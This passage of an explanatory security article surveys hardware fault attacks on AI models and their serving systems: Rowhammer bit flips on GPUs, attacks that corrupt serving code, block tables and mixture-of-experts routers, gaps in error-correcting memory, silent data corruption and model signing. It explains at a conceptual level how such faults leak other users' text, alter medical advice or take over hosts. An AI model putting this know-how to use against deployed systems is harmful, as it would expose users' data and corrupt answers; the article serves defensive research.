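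Li and colleagues also tested a defence called DeepDyve, in which a smaller model checks the main model's answers. Both models used the damaged library, so both failed together. A second model can't serve as an independent check if it depends on the same code. The false-positive rate rose to 99.42%, so the checker could no longer separate good answers from bad ones. The paper counts this as a failure of the defence, although an operator whose checker raised an alarm on almost every answer would at least know that something was wrong.

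### Models compiled into programs

PyTorch traditionally runs a model using general-purpose code that reads a description of the model's structure and carries it out. Compilers such as TVM and Glow instead turn the model into its own program. The layer order and loop sizes become machine instructions, and the weights are stored in a separate part of the file.

In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied 16 compiled neural networks, built from three large network designs and three datasets. They found that each program's code contained an average of 16,599 bits that could each do serious damage if flipped. In physical Rowhammer attacks on DDR4 memory, an average of 1.4 flips reduced a model to random guessing. A single flip was enough in 71.1% of the attacks, and three or fewer were enough in 95.6%. Flips could also distort the output of models that generate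 images.

The attacker shares a machine with the model and knows its structure but not its weights. Programs with the same structure but different weights had many vulnerable bits in common. Structures are often public, so keeping the weights secret offers little protection against this attack.

Quantization didn't help either, although it had raised the number of flips needed in earlier attacks on weights by as much as 23 times. It limits how much one flip can change a weight, but not the effect of reading the wrong part of memory or leaving a loop too soon. Chen and colleagues found that some flips changed the program's control flow and others changed the data it worked on.

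### Host code that directs the GPU

FrameFlip and the attacks on compiled programs both damage code that performs the model's arithmetic on a CPU. For large language models, that arithmetic runs on GPUs, directed by software on the host. *JITterFlip* (Wang et al., August 2026) showed that flipping one bit in the host's memory can disrupt the GPU's work without touching GPU memory, the weights or the GPU kernels.

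They studied two decisions that the host makes repeatedly. The first is which compiled version of the model to use. If the host wrongly rejects a suitable version, it falls back on a slower path that still computes the correct answer. The second is whether and how to submit work to the GPU. If the host omits work or submits it wrongly, later steps run without the right results and the output becomes gibberish. In both cases the server keeps running and returns a completed response.

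Wang and colleagues measured gibberish by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a known text. Perplexity is 1 if the model always gives the correct next token a probability of 1, and 150,000 if it always spreads probability evenly over 150,000 tokens. It can be much higher if the model puts nearly all the probability on wrong tokens. For the two models that also accept images, they calculated perplexity on the correct answers to three multiple-choice questions instead.

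These are the results of the physical Rowhammer attacks, in which one flip caused the gibberish and a different one caused the delay:

| Model | Normal perplexity | Perplexity after a flip | Normal response time | Response time after a flip | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.78 | 2,524 | 0.85 s | 105.9 s | 125 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 24.12 | 120 million | 0.79 s | 76.5 s | 97 times |
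| Gemma-3-4B | 56.92 | 411 million | 0.73 s | 77.9 s | 106 times |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.04 | 14,600 | 1.05 s | 107.3 s | 103 times |

The slow responses contained the same tokens as the normal ones, so a defence that checks only whether the output is correct would miss this attack. An operator who monitors response times would probably notice a hundredfold delay quickly, but could easily blame heavy traffic or a faulty update. Wang and colleagues suggest also recording how often the server recompiles a model or falls back to a slower path.

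The attacker in this study needs no knowledge of the model. The same faults often worked on several models because they share the serving code. In separate software tests on four models, ten bit flips each made at least one model take at least twice as long, and five of these slowed all four. The affected models took between 2 and 182 times as long.

Wang and colleagues also tried two defences designed for weights, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters. LM-Fix detected and repaired all four injected weight flips. FaR, which rearranges parts of the network to make it less sensitive, raised the number of weight flips needed to double the perplexity from two to six. Neither defence helped when the flip was in the serving code, which they don't cover. Requests still took 184 times as long with LM-Fix and 206 times as long with FaR, compared with 188 times without a defence.

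The researchers ran the physical attacks on one desktop computer with DDR4 memory that had no error correction (ECC). They did not test servers with ECC or the newer DDR5 memory. Each timing came from one fixed request with a 32-token response, so the slowdown could be quite different on a server handling many requests at once. The results also apply to one version of PyTorch's compiler, and other versions would have the relevant code in different places. Whether real attackers would have the access they need is a separate question.

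### Another user's stored text

*BlockJack*, by Wang and colleagues, targets something further removed from the arithmetic, the block table, which records where the server has stored each request's part of the KV cache.

An operating system keeps a similar record, called a page table. Each program uses its own numbering for memory, and the page table translates those numbers into real locations. Two programs can both use "page 3" because the table maps each one to a different place. Earlier researchers used Rowhammer to change page-table entries, so that when a program made an ordinary read, the processor followed the changed entry and gave it access to memory that belonged to something else.

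The block table does the same job for the KV cache. In the earlier example, changing request A's entry from 7 to 5 sent request A to request B's block. That takes only one flipped bit, because 7 is 111 in binary and 5 is 101. A check that only rejects block numbers outside the allowed range would accept the 5. A network can tolerate many random changes to its weights, but nearly any change to a table entry makes it point to the wrong place.

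If the fault changes the attacker's entry, the response the attacker receives can reveal what another user wrote. In one example, the attacker asked about flu while another user asked about treatment for stage 2 lung cancer. After the fault, the attacker received an answer that discussed lung cancer, surgery and chemotherapy. If the fault changes the victim's entry instead, the model answers the victim using text the attacker supplied.

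Wang and colleagues tested seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. Changing one table entry directly in software exposed the other user's text in all seven. They reproduced both kinds of result in two other serving systems, SGLang and Sonar.

To measure the harm from altered answers, they built 248 medical scenarios from real patients' messages to an online consultation service. In each scenario, the fault replaced the victim's symptoms with a milder description of the same complaint. For instance, a victim with crushing chest pain and a numb arm might get advice meant for someone with heartburn. Five language models judged whether the new answer recommended less urgent care and whether it still seemed to fit the victim's question. Between 5.2% and 41.1% of answers met both conditions, depending on the model and the judge.

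That range reflects differences among the judges as much as differences among the models. For Llama-3.2-1B, one judge put the figure at 5.2% and another at 31.9%. The judges agreed more on the ranking, and all five placed both Gemma models among the three most affected. Before the main test, the researchers checked whether each judge could spot answers written for a different patient. The judges caught 89.4% to 98.9% of these mismatched answers and wrongly flagged 1.4% to 9.4% of the matching ones. This supports their judgement of whether an answer fits the question, but it doesn't test their ratings of medical urgency.

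Two comparisons suggest that the answers followed the substituted text. When the attacker described somewhat more serious symptoms, the share of less urgent answers fell by 7.8 to 12.9 percentage points. When the attacker described a different complaint, that share hardly changed, but the share of answers that fitted the victim's question fell by 11.4 to 19.4 points. A victim would be more likely to notice these mismatched answers.

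The physical test was much smaller, using Llama-3.2-1B on an ordinary processor with the block table in the host's memory. The researchers made 20 attempts of up to 90 minutes each, exposing another request's text in 3 of 10 and altering an answer in 8 of 10. But they had advantages that their assumed attacker wouldn't have. They used a special operating system module to put the table on a susceptible part of memory, and they paused the server while they caused the flip. In a separate test without the module, the table landed in the right place in 36 of 302 tries. The physical test shows that a real bit flip can have these effects, but not that an ordinary user of a shared machine could carry out the whole attack.

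They also did not carry out a physical attack on a block table in GPU memory, where newer versions of vLLM keep it. On a long-running server, it also becomes hard for the attacker to predict which block holds whose text, so a fault could expose or alter an unintended user's conversation, or do nothing useful.

Wang and colleagues reported the problem to the developers of vLLM and SGLang on 15 September 2026 and to those of Sonar on 24 September. The vLLM team confirmed it as a vulnerability on 22 September, and Sonar's maintainer reproduced it on 10 November. Both projects then wrote patches that make the server keep a separate record, in host memory, of the blocks its scheduler assigned to each request. Before the server uses an entry in the block table, it compares the entry with that record and stops if they differ.

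Both patches rejected every corrupted entry in the researchers' tests, and normal requests still completed. The comparison slows inference somewhat, although the paper gives no figure. The comparison confirms that a request is using the right block, but not that the keys and values inside are correct. An operator could also give each customer a separate server with its own cache, so that a wrong block number could never lead to another customer's text. That would lose much of the efficiency of processing many customers' requests together.

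### A weight that chooses the path

Some faults in weights can also change what a model runs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, but only a few process each token. A router with its own weights scores each expert, and the highest-scoring ones run. If four experts score 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.1, and the model uses the top two, the first and second run. If a flipped bit in the router lowers the second score to 0.9, the first and third run instead.

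In the Groundhog study (August 2026), Lin and colleagues found that a few experts are especially active when a model is about to end its response. An attacker who keeps the router from choosing them can make the model continue long after it would normally stop. The text may still make sense, but a customer who pays by the token gets a larger bill. The attacker must know the router's weights, which are public for many of these models, and must share hardware with the server.

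Lin and colleagues studied six models with 15.7 to 80 billion parameters. Across four models, disabling fewer than four experts on average increased output length by an average of 5,912%. They switched the experts off directly, so this result is an upper bound on what bit flips could achieve. The percentage also depends on the task. Some of the tests asked the model to classify a short text, which normally takes only a few tokens, and the output limit was 1,024 tokens. Reaching that limit is an enormous percentage increase for a short classification but would be a modest one for a long essay.

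### How close these faults are to the classic glitch

The microcontroller experiments that skip instructions use the same kind of fault as the pay-TV glitch. Smartcard hackers wanted to get past a check, but skipping instructions in a neural network mostly corrupted its output.

FrameFlip and JITterFlip have a similar effect to the glitch: the program takes a branch that it should not have taken. JITterFlip causes a slowdown by making the server reject a compiled version that it could have used, whereas the pay-TV smartcard treated a failed check as a success. The attacks differ physically. In experiments on another ARM chip, Moro and colleagues saw electromagnetic glitches corrupt an instruction's bits on the way from memory to the processor, which turned it into another instruction. An attacker could hardly control which one, whereas Rowhammer attacks on stored code control the replacement,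 and the new instruction stays in place for later requests.

| Case | What the fault changes | How long the change lasts | Does the program take a wrong branch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips on microcontrollers | One execution of an instruction | One inference | Often |
| FrameFlip | Stored code in a shared library | Until the system reboots | Yes |
| Compiled models | Stored code of the model itself | While the damaged copy stays in memory | Sometimes |
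| JITterFlip | Stored code in the host's serving software | While the damaged copy stays in memory | Yes |
| BlockJack | A block number | Until the server rewrites the entry | No |
| Groundhog | A weight in the router | Until someone reloads the model | No, but the wrong experts run |

BlockJack and Groundhog are data faults. In Groundhog, the router correctly picks the highest scores, but one of the scores is wrong. A check that covers the router's weights could catch the flip. Checking only which experts ran would be less conclusive, because different inputs should use different experts. BlockJack leaves even fewer signs in the execution path because, without the new validation step, the server runs the right instructions in the right order but reads the wrong person's text.

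## Which deployed systems fit the attack's assumptions?

Shared GPUs, computers that run untrusted programs, and small devices in an attacker's possession fit the assumptions of published attacks fairly well. A large provider's dedicated machines fit them badly, because customers send text and don't run their own programs on the same machine as the model. The fit also depends heavily on the type of memory, and researchers have tested gaming and workstation GPUs far more than those in large data centres.

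### What the attacker needs

Almost every attack on a server requires the attacker to already have a program running on the machine that holds the model. The program must run on the same GPU as the model to flip bits in GPU memory. The microcontroller attacks instead require the attacker to have the device on a laboratory bench.

The memory must also be susceptible to fault injection. An attacker who rents part of a cloud machine can't choose its memory chips, and the ROBBIN tests showed that chips differ considerably in susceptibility.

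The attacks differ in how much the attacker must know. OneFlip requires the exact weights, while the attack by Abumandour and colleagues requires only the model's architecture. JITterFlip requires no knowledge of the model, but it depends on the version of the serving software, much of which is open source.

Preparation can take hours, because the attacker must find out which cells can flip. The map of these cells is valid only for the machine it was made on, so moving a model to another server would force the attacker to start again.

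Most of the attacks also have obvious effects, so they would do lasting harm only if nobody was watching for those effects or if a few minutes of bad output were enough to cause it.

### How Rowhammer reached the GPU

For years, researchers studied Rowhammer mainly in CPU memory, but large models usually keep their weights in GPU memory, which looked harder to attack. A read from GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, compared with about 60 for CPU memory, so a simple program can't access a row as often. GPU memory also refreshes more frequently, leaving less time for charge to leak away. Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI, also doesn't publish how their memory is laid out.

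In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) attacked an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. They tested four banks of its 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, each with thousands of rows, and produced eight bit flips.

A single bit flip was enough to ruin a model. The researchers attacked five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights by flipping the top exponent bit of a weight. Accuracy fell by between 56 and 80 percentage points. According to Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, the worst case was a fall from 80% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing. The smaller drops were probably just as destructive, because one of the five models was AlexNet, which classifies only about 56% of images correctly when intact.

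The attacker in this study can run GPU kernels with an ordinary user's privileges and shares the GPU with the victim, so both have data in the same memory bank. Lin and colleagues explain that this can happen when a cloud service divides a GPU's time among several customers. They also assume that ECC is off. Amazon and Google let customers turn it off, and customers have a reason to, because ECC can slow this type of GPU and reduce its usable memory.

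The team reported the problem to Nvidia in January 2025, and later to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Nvidia confirmed it and recommends ECC as the main defence, although *GPUThor* (2026) describes a newer attack that bypasses ECC.

### From the GPU to the host computer

GPUHammer only corrupted data in GPU memory. In April 2026, two teams working independently published attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that gave them control of the whole computer, as Schneier (2026) reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. Both attacks corrupt the GPU's page tables, which lets the attacker's program read and write the GPU's memory and then the host's main memory.

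Both teams also caused many more flips than GPUHammer, which averaged two per bank. *GPUThor* reports an average of 94.8 for GDDRHammer, or about 758 flips per gigabyte (one bit in 11 million). The best attacks on DDR4, the main memory in many servers and desktops, have flipped up to 550,000 bits per gigabyte. GeForge produced 202 flips on the RTX A6000 and 1,171 on the RTX 3060, a gaming card. On the machine with the RTX 3060, the attacker gained a root shell, a command line with complete control of the computer. According to the researchers' website, *GPU Memory Exploits*, the attacker can start from an account with no special privileges.

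GDDRHammer and GeForge work only if the computer's IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can access. According to Schneier, it is off by default in the start-up settings, so many owners may never have turned it on.

*GPUBreach* (2026) describes a third attack, which appeared a day later and took control of the host even with the IOMMU on. The attack combined bit flips with newly discovered flaws in Nvidia's driver, the host software that controls the GPU (heise online, *GPUBreach*). Fixing the driver could close that route to the host, but it wouldn't prevent the bit flips.

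Most existing Rowhammer defences protect the CPU's memory, and an attacker can now avoid them by starting in the GPU's memory. *New Rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running Nvidia GPUs* (2026) quotes researchers who conclude that future defences must cover both memories.

### Which types of memory are susceptible

Whether these attacks could affect a GPU depends largely on its type of memory. One of the 2026 teams tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 and found most of them vulnerable, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. The same team could not compromise cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7. Lin and colleagues collected most of the other results in this table from earlier studies. Fewer accesses means the memory is more susceptible.

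| Memory | Typical use | What tests found |
|---|---|---|
| DDR4 | Servers and desktops | Flips after about 10,000 accesses |
| DDR5 | Newer servers and desktops | Flips in some modules |
| LPDDR4 | Phones and other mobile devices | Flips after about 4,800 accesses |
| GDDR6 | Gaming and workstation GPUs, some of them in clouds | Flips in most GPUs tested |
| GDDR6X and GDDR7 | More recent gaming and workstation GPUs | No successful attack in the 2026 tests |
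| HBM2 | Data-centre GPUs | Flips after about 20,000 accesses, on special test equipment |
| HBM2e and HBM3 | Newer data-centre GPUs | No published study as of 2025 |

The last two rows matter most for large language models. Data-centre GPUs such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. The HBM2 result shows that stacked memory isn't immune, but the testers used equipment that controls the memory directly. An attacker would have to work through a GPU and any protections it has. GPUHammer, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach all flipped bits in GDDR6.

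A failed attack is only weak evidence that a memory type is safe. GDDR6 looked fairly resistant in 2025, when GPUHammer produced eight bit flips, but within a year other researchers had found dozens per bank. GDDR6X, GDDR7 and newer HBM might be much safer, or researchers may not have found a method that works on them.

### Four kinds of deployment

The next table compares the attacker's needs with four common settings. An edge device, such as a camera or an electronic lock, runs a model itself instead of sending data to a server. The entries are rough judgements, and individual systems will differ.

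| What the attacker needs | Shared cloud GPU | Provider's dedicated machines | Workstation running untrusted code | Edge device in the attacker's hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code running beside the model | Yes | Only after a break-in | Yes | Not needed for glitches |
| Susceptible memory | Depends on the GPU | Unclear for newer HBM | Likely with GDDR6 and no ECC | Not needed for glitches |
| Knowledge of the model or software | Often partial | Partial, with weights often secret | Often complete | Possible to gain by studying another copy |
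| Time | As long as the rental lasts | Until the operator notices | As long as the program runs | Almost unlimited |
| No monitoring | Unlikely for long | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |

GPUHammer's assumptions fit a cloud GPU only if customers share its memory. A customer who rents a whole GPU could damage only their own model. The attacks that reach the host could in principle remove that limit. In practice, a cloud provider that gives a customer's virtual machine direct use of a GPU normally turns on the IOMMU, which blocks GDDRHammer and GeForge. The driver that GPUBreach exploits would often belong to the customer's own virtual machine in such a system, and taking over that machine would not by itself give the attacker control of the provider's computer. The risk is therefore greatest where several customers' programs run on one GPU under a single operating system.

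When a provider runs a chatbot on dedicated machines, users can choose the prompt but not the GPU kernels that process it, and none of the Rowhammer attacks described so far works through prompts alone. Some providers also run code for their customers, for example to let a model test a program it has written. If that code runs on separate machines, it doesn't share physical memory with the model. An attacker would first have to break into the provider's servers or get help from an employee. The weights are also often secret, and a large provider has good reasons to monitor response times and answer quality.

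**A workstation that runs untrusted code** meets most of the assumptions. It may have a GDDR6 card, an IOMMU that is off by default, and a downloaded model whose weights anyone can read. But an untrusted program running under the owner's account can usually change the model's files directly, so an attacker has little need for a hardware fault. The attacks matter more on a shared computer, such as one in a university laboratory, where separate accounts are supposed to keep users' work apart.

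An attacker who has **physical possession of an edge device** can open it, try again after each failure, and practise on another copy. The owner of a device seldom gains anything by breaking its model, unless the device protects something on another person's behalf, as a pay-TV card does. A lock with face recognition is a good example of a vulnerable device, because Gaine and colleagues made a chip repeat its previous answer, and a lock that did this could open for an attacker after admitting an authorised user. But they worked under favourable laboratory conditions and on a very small network, so their results are weak evidence about language models on phones.

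### Altered weights without a hardware fault

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium attracted wide attention with a demonstration that targeted the hardware under AI models. It gave the research first to CNN, whose headline, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), suggests a hardware attack like the ones above. In one example, the researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home.

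The published accounts describe an ordinary write to memory by a compromised component, not a hardware fault. Eclypsium's report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), warns that "a sufficiently privileged component" can change a model after the usual checks have finished. Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish summary of the CNN story, names two such components, the data processing unit (a processor in many servers that handles network traffic and other data) and the baseboard management controller (a small separate computer that lets administrators control a server remotely). An attacker who controls the data processing unit can read and change the code and data in the server's memory if certain protections are off.

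The attack took less than a minute, according to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026). The report also gives Nvidia's reply that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block them. This reply is consistent with Eclypsium's findings, since the attack requires some protections to be off and Eclypsium agrees that their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them. The disagreement is about how many servers run without these protections, which a demonstration on one platform can't establish.

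Eclypsium and Nvidia both have commercial interests in this work. Eclypsium sells a product that checks the hardware and low-level software of servers, and its *AI Data Center Security* advertises the product to operators of AI data centres. Nvidia sells the hardware and had just announced its own security platform. In *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, published on Eclypsium's website, Garland (2026) explains that Nvidia was also a partner in the demonstration. Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the work at CNN's request and found it credible. Their judgement supports the claim that the attack can work, but two striking answers from a model are little evidence of how reliably an attacker could control its output.

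### Evidence of real attacks

Pay-TV pirates used fault attacks outside research, but researchers carried out all the attacks on neural networks described so far in simulations or on equipment they controlled. Eclypsium's work was also a demonstration. None of these cases is a confirmed fault attack on someone else's deployed model.

Fault injection into deployed models has been shown to be possible, but it is not yet a known criminal practice. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, since a flipped weight disappears when the operator reloads the model, and an operator who found a strange result might blame a faulty memory chip and replace it. Still, attacks that reduce a model to guessing would be hard to overlook, and quiet backdoors have proved the least reliable on real hardware.

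### Are there easier ways to do the same damage?

The main objection to worrying about these attacks is that anyone who can carry them out has simpler options. A person who already controls a server can copy its data, steal the weights, change the answers directly or switch the service off. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the host machine as the easiest target in an AI system because it depends on so much software. Attackers can also get in through the management controllers. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the software of controllers used in data centres and built nine working exploits for them.

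An ordinary program can also change weights more precisely than Rowhammer can. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) describe a laboratory test in which a malicious Python module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory. Their company, Stealthium, sells software to detect this kind of tampering. The module used a published method called Rank-One Model Editing, which multiplies a column of numbers by a row of numbers and adds the resulting grid to a table of weights. If the column and row have 4,096 numbers each, the edit can adjust up to 16.8 million weights together to change a particular answer. Rowhammer can flip bits only in susceptible memory cells, and in most of the physical tests on language models it produced guesses or gibberish.

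The objection that an attacker would have simpler options is much weaker when the attacker doesn't yet control anything important. In GPUHammer, the attacker has an ordinary account and no permission to touch the victim's data. The operating system forbids the usual simpler options, and the bit flip gets around that restriction. Faults can cross a boundary between users even when the software that enforces it has no bugs.

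GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach show that an attacker can use a fault to take over a host, so it makes little sense to treat takeover as an easier alternative to fault injection. But an attacker who has gained complete control this way no longer needs to flip bits in a model. Ruining a classifier's accuracy would be a poor use of access that also allows theft, spying or precise changes to the weights.

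Another common reply is that a fault leaves the model's files unchanged, so checks on those files still pass. This is also true of Eclypsium's attack and the Python module, which changed only the copy in memory. An attacker with enough access to write to that memory can therefore avoid file checks without Rowhammer.

The objection is strong for a provider's dedicated machines, where the attacker must break in first, and for a personal workstation, where an untrusted program can already change most of what matters. It is weak when customers who don't trust each other share a GPU, or when the holder of a locked device has no other way to control it.

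Operators who consider Rowhammer unlikely still have a reason to check weights in memory, because the same check could detect changes made by either a bit flip or a malicious program. An attacker with full control of the host might disable the check or falsify its result, but one who can only flip a few bits in GPU memory usually could not.

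## What do error-correcting memory and load-time signatures miss?

Error-correcting memory can miss three or more flipped bits that lie close together, and it can't detect a wrong result computed by the processor. A server that checks a model's signature only at load time misses every later change. Both protections are worth having, but neither can show that a model's weights are still correct after it has been running for a week.

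### How three flips can pass as a repair

ECC adds check bits to each small chunk of data. The extended Hamming code is a simple example that can correct one flipped bit and detect two, like the ECC on Nvidia's workstation GPUs. Its smallest useful version stores four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and four check bits in positions 1, 2, 4 and 8. The memory controller, the circuit that reads and writes the memory, sets the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

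| Check | Positions it covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Overall | All eight |

For the data 1011, the controller stores 01100110. When it reads the word back, it recounts the 1s in each group. If only one bit has flipped, the overall check fails, and the numbers of the other failed checks add up to the position of the error.

| Bits that flip | Checks that fail | What the controller does |
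|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 4 and overall | Repairs bit 5 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 and 2 | Reports an error it can't repair |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 1 and overall | "Repairs" bit 1, which was correct |

Two flips leave the overall count of 1s even, so that check passes while others fail. A single flip can't cause that combination, so the controller reports an error. But three flips make the count odd, as one flip does. In the last row, the failed checks correspond to bit 1, so the controller flips it and produces 11001100. Every check now passes, and the program receives 0110 instead of 1011.

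Any two valid words in this code differ in at least four bits, a minimum distance of 4. A single flip leaves the stored word one bit from the original and at least three from any other valid word. Two flips can leave it halfway between two valid words, so the controller can't tell which is right. Three flips can leave it one bit from a wrong word, and the controller then flips that bit too.

### What ECC costs and what gets past it

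*GPUThor* reports that ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory on these GPUs, or about 3 gigabytes on a 48-gigabyte card, and can slow the card by up to 10%.

Nvidia doesn't publish its error-correcting code. *GPUThor* infers from experiments that every 16 bytes (128 bits) of data have one byte of check bits. That can't be quite right if the code detects every double flip, because an extended Hamming code with r check bits can protect at most 2^(r−1) − r data bits. This limit is 4 for the example above and 120 for a code with eight check bits. Either the check bits work together over larger chunks of data, or some double flips go undetected.

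ECC stopped the earlier GPU attacks because they flipped few bits, and those bits rarely fell in the same 16-byte chunk. GPUThor, published in August 2026, flips many more. The researchers tested four memory banks on each of four Nvidia workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, they produced between 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 758 for the strongest earlier attack. ECC could have repaired more than 99% of the roughly 189,000 flips in total, but 387 chunks had two flips and two chunks had three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the chunks with two flips and both of the chunks with three.

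The researchers could test ECC only on the A6000, because the other cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't let them turn it on. In August, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported 11 detected errors and one silent corruption after a day of testing on one bank. The conference version of the paper, from November, reports 94 detected errors, about one an hour, and one silent corruption across four banks. In the silent corruption, the GPU recorded a successful repair but changed a fourth bit, as in the triple-flip example.

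A detected error still stops every program on the card, which stays unusable until someone resets it. If each reset takes 18 minutes, an attacker could keep the card out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. The A6000 flagged itself as defective within 18 hours, after the ninth such error in one memory bank.

The attack also gave an ordinary program full control of the host computer while ECC was on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says this worked on all four cards, but the researchers showed it only on the A6000. They found no bit flips on the GPUs they tested with high-bandwidth memory, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. The results therefore show ECC failures only on one generation of workstation cards, whereas most large models run on data-centre GPUs.

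Nvidia had recommended ECC as the main defence, but changed its advice in response. Its August 2026 notice, as summarised by OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers, recommends turning on both ECC and the IOMMU rather than relying on ECC alone. It also advises operators to monitor ECC errors and unexpected resets, and to review which users share a GPU. Monitoring should catch a careless attacker, since 94 of the 95 errors that ECC couldn't repair triggered an alarm. However, the researchers describe a slower form of preparation that avoids these alarms, and the GPU's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

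A stronger code could correct more flips but would need more check bits and memory traffic. According to *GPUThor*, newer GPUs can limit a detected error to the program that triggered it. This reduces disruption but doesn't help when ECC has wrongly repaired an error.

### Errors that begin in the processor

ECC protects a number only while it is in memory. Suppose a GPU reads 3 and 5 correctly, but a faulty circuit multiplies them to get 14. The memory controller calculates check bits for 14 and stores them with it. Every later read passes the ECC check because 14 still matches its check bits. The same would happen if an attacker caused the error with a voltage glitch.

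Most of the good evidence on such errors comes from accidents in large training clusters. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. These GPUs sometimes computed wrong results without warning. The number of ECC errors on a card was unrelated to the corruption, and temperatures and clock speeds looked normal.

Some of the GPUs failed only on certain kinds of arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues tested four that had gone wrong during matrix multiplication. All four were accurate in the two 16-bit formats that language models commonly use, but each failed in at least one other format. Inference in 16-bit formats could still be affected, because a second ByteDance study found a GPU whose errors appeared only in 16-bit matrix instructions.

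A wrong number can also cause problems far from where it arose. In one case, an error corrupted the table that recorded which expert should process each token in a mixture-of-experts model. The program crashed several lines later, in correct code, so engineers suspected a software bug.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's individual logic gates, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Faults that flipped bits in a result usually flipped more than one, and other faults turned the result into zero, infinity or "not a number". A defence designed for single flipped bits would therefore be poorly suited to many of these errors.

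### How often silent corruption happens

The second ByteDance study, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), monitored training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents of silent data corruption, caused by 13 faulty GPUs. Only three led to a visible failure. The other operators' figures below are similar where comparable, although each company counted differently.

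| Operator | Setting | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, from Lei and colleagues | Training, 35 million GPU-hours | One incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about every 8 days on 10,000 GPUs |
| Meta, cited by Zheng and colleagues | Training on 16,000 GPUs | A hardware failure every 2.78 hours, 1.4% of them silent corruption, or about one every 8 days |
| Google, cited by Zheng and colleagues | Clusters of its own AI chips | One every one to two weeks |

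Meta (2025) also estimates that silent corruption affects about one device in a thousand, whereas random bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays had fallen to one per million devices. It attributes the increase to denser circuits in AI chips. All these figures include only detected errors, so the true rates are probably higher.

The table covers training. A GPU that serves users does different work, so its error rate may differ, and its errors have different consequences. Meta warns that one faulty device can give wrong results to thousands of users, and that small errors are hard to trace.

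Testing hardware before deployment misses many faults. According to Zheng and colleagues, standard tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs, because many errors appear only with particular operations and input values. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Lei and colleagues found that the manufacturer's tests caught two of eight faulty machines, but these were unusually difficult cases because all eight had passed an earlier round of tests.

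In one of the eight, a single bit flipped in a number stored in high-bandwidth memory. ECC should correct single-bit errors, but it neither corrected nor reported this one. Lei and colleagues suspect that the ECC mechanism had failed.

Operators have had more success by checking the real computation. ByteDance's monitoring system compares results that training already calculates twice, and checks some other operations with checksums, which are short summaries of the data. It slowed training by only 0.86%. Ordinary inference repeats far fewer calculations, so the same method would probably slow it more. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), from Meta, describes a test that repeats a computation on all the GPUs in one machine and removes the machine from service if one GPU's result differs from the rest. The test catches more than twice as much silent corruption as the manufacturer's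 own tool.

An operator with thousands of GPUs therefore has good reason to check results even if nobody attacks them. But methods that work against accidents may not be enough against an attacker. Every incident that Lei and colleagues found came from a GPU that kept making errors, so they could remove the faulty GPUs, and the number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the study to five in the second. Replacing a GPU does little to stop an attacker who can flip bits in the new one.

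### What a signature on a model proves

Signatures address tampering with a model's files before they reach the server. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents an open standard that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed with industry partners, including Google and Nvidia.

The publisher's software hashes each file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the whole manifest once. The signature sits in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model (OpenSSF, 2025). The user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and checks that the signature is valid and belongs to a publisher the user trusts. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how a public log can record signatures, which makes it possible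 to confirm who signed a model without managing long-lived keys.

An attacker who changes a file and then edits the manifest to match will invalidate the signature. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without changing a model's main weights, so the manifest must cover every parameter.

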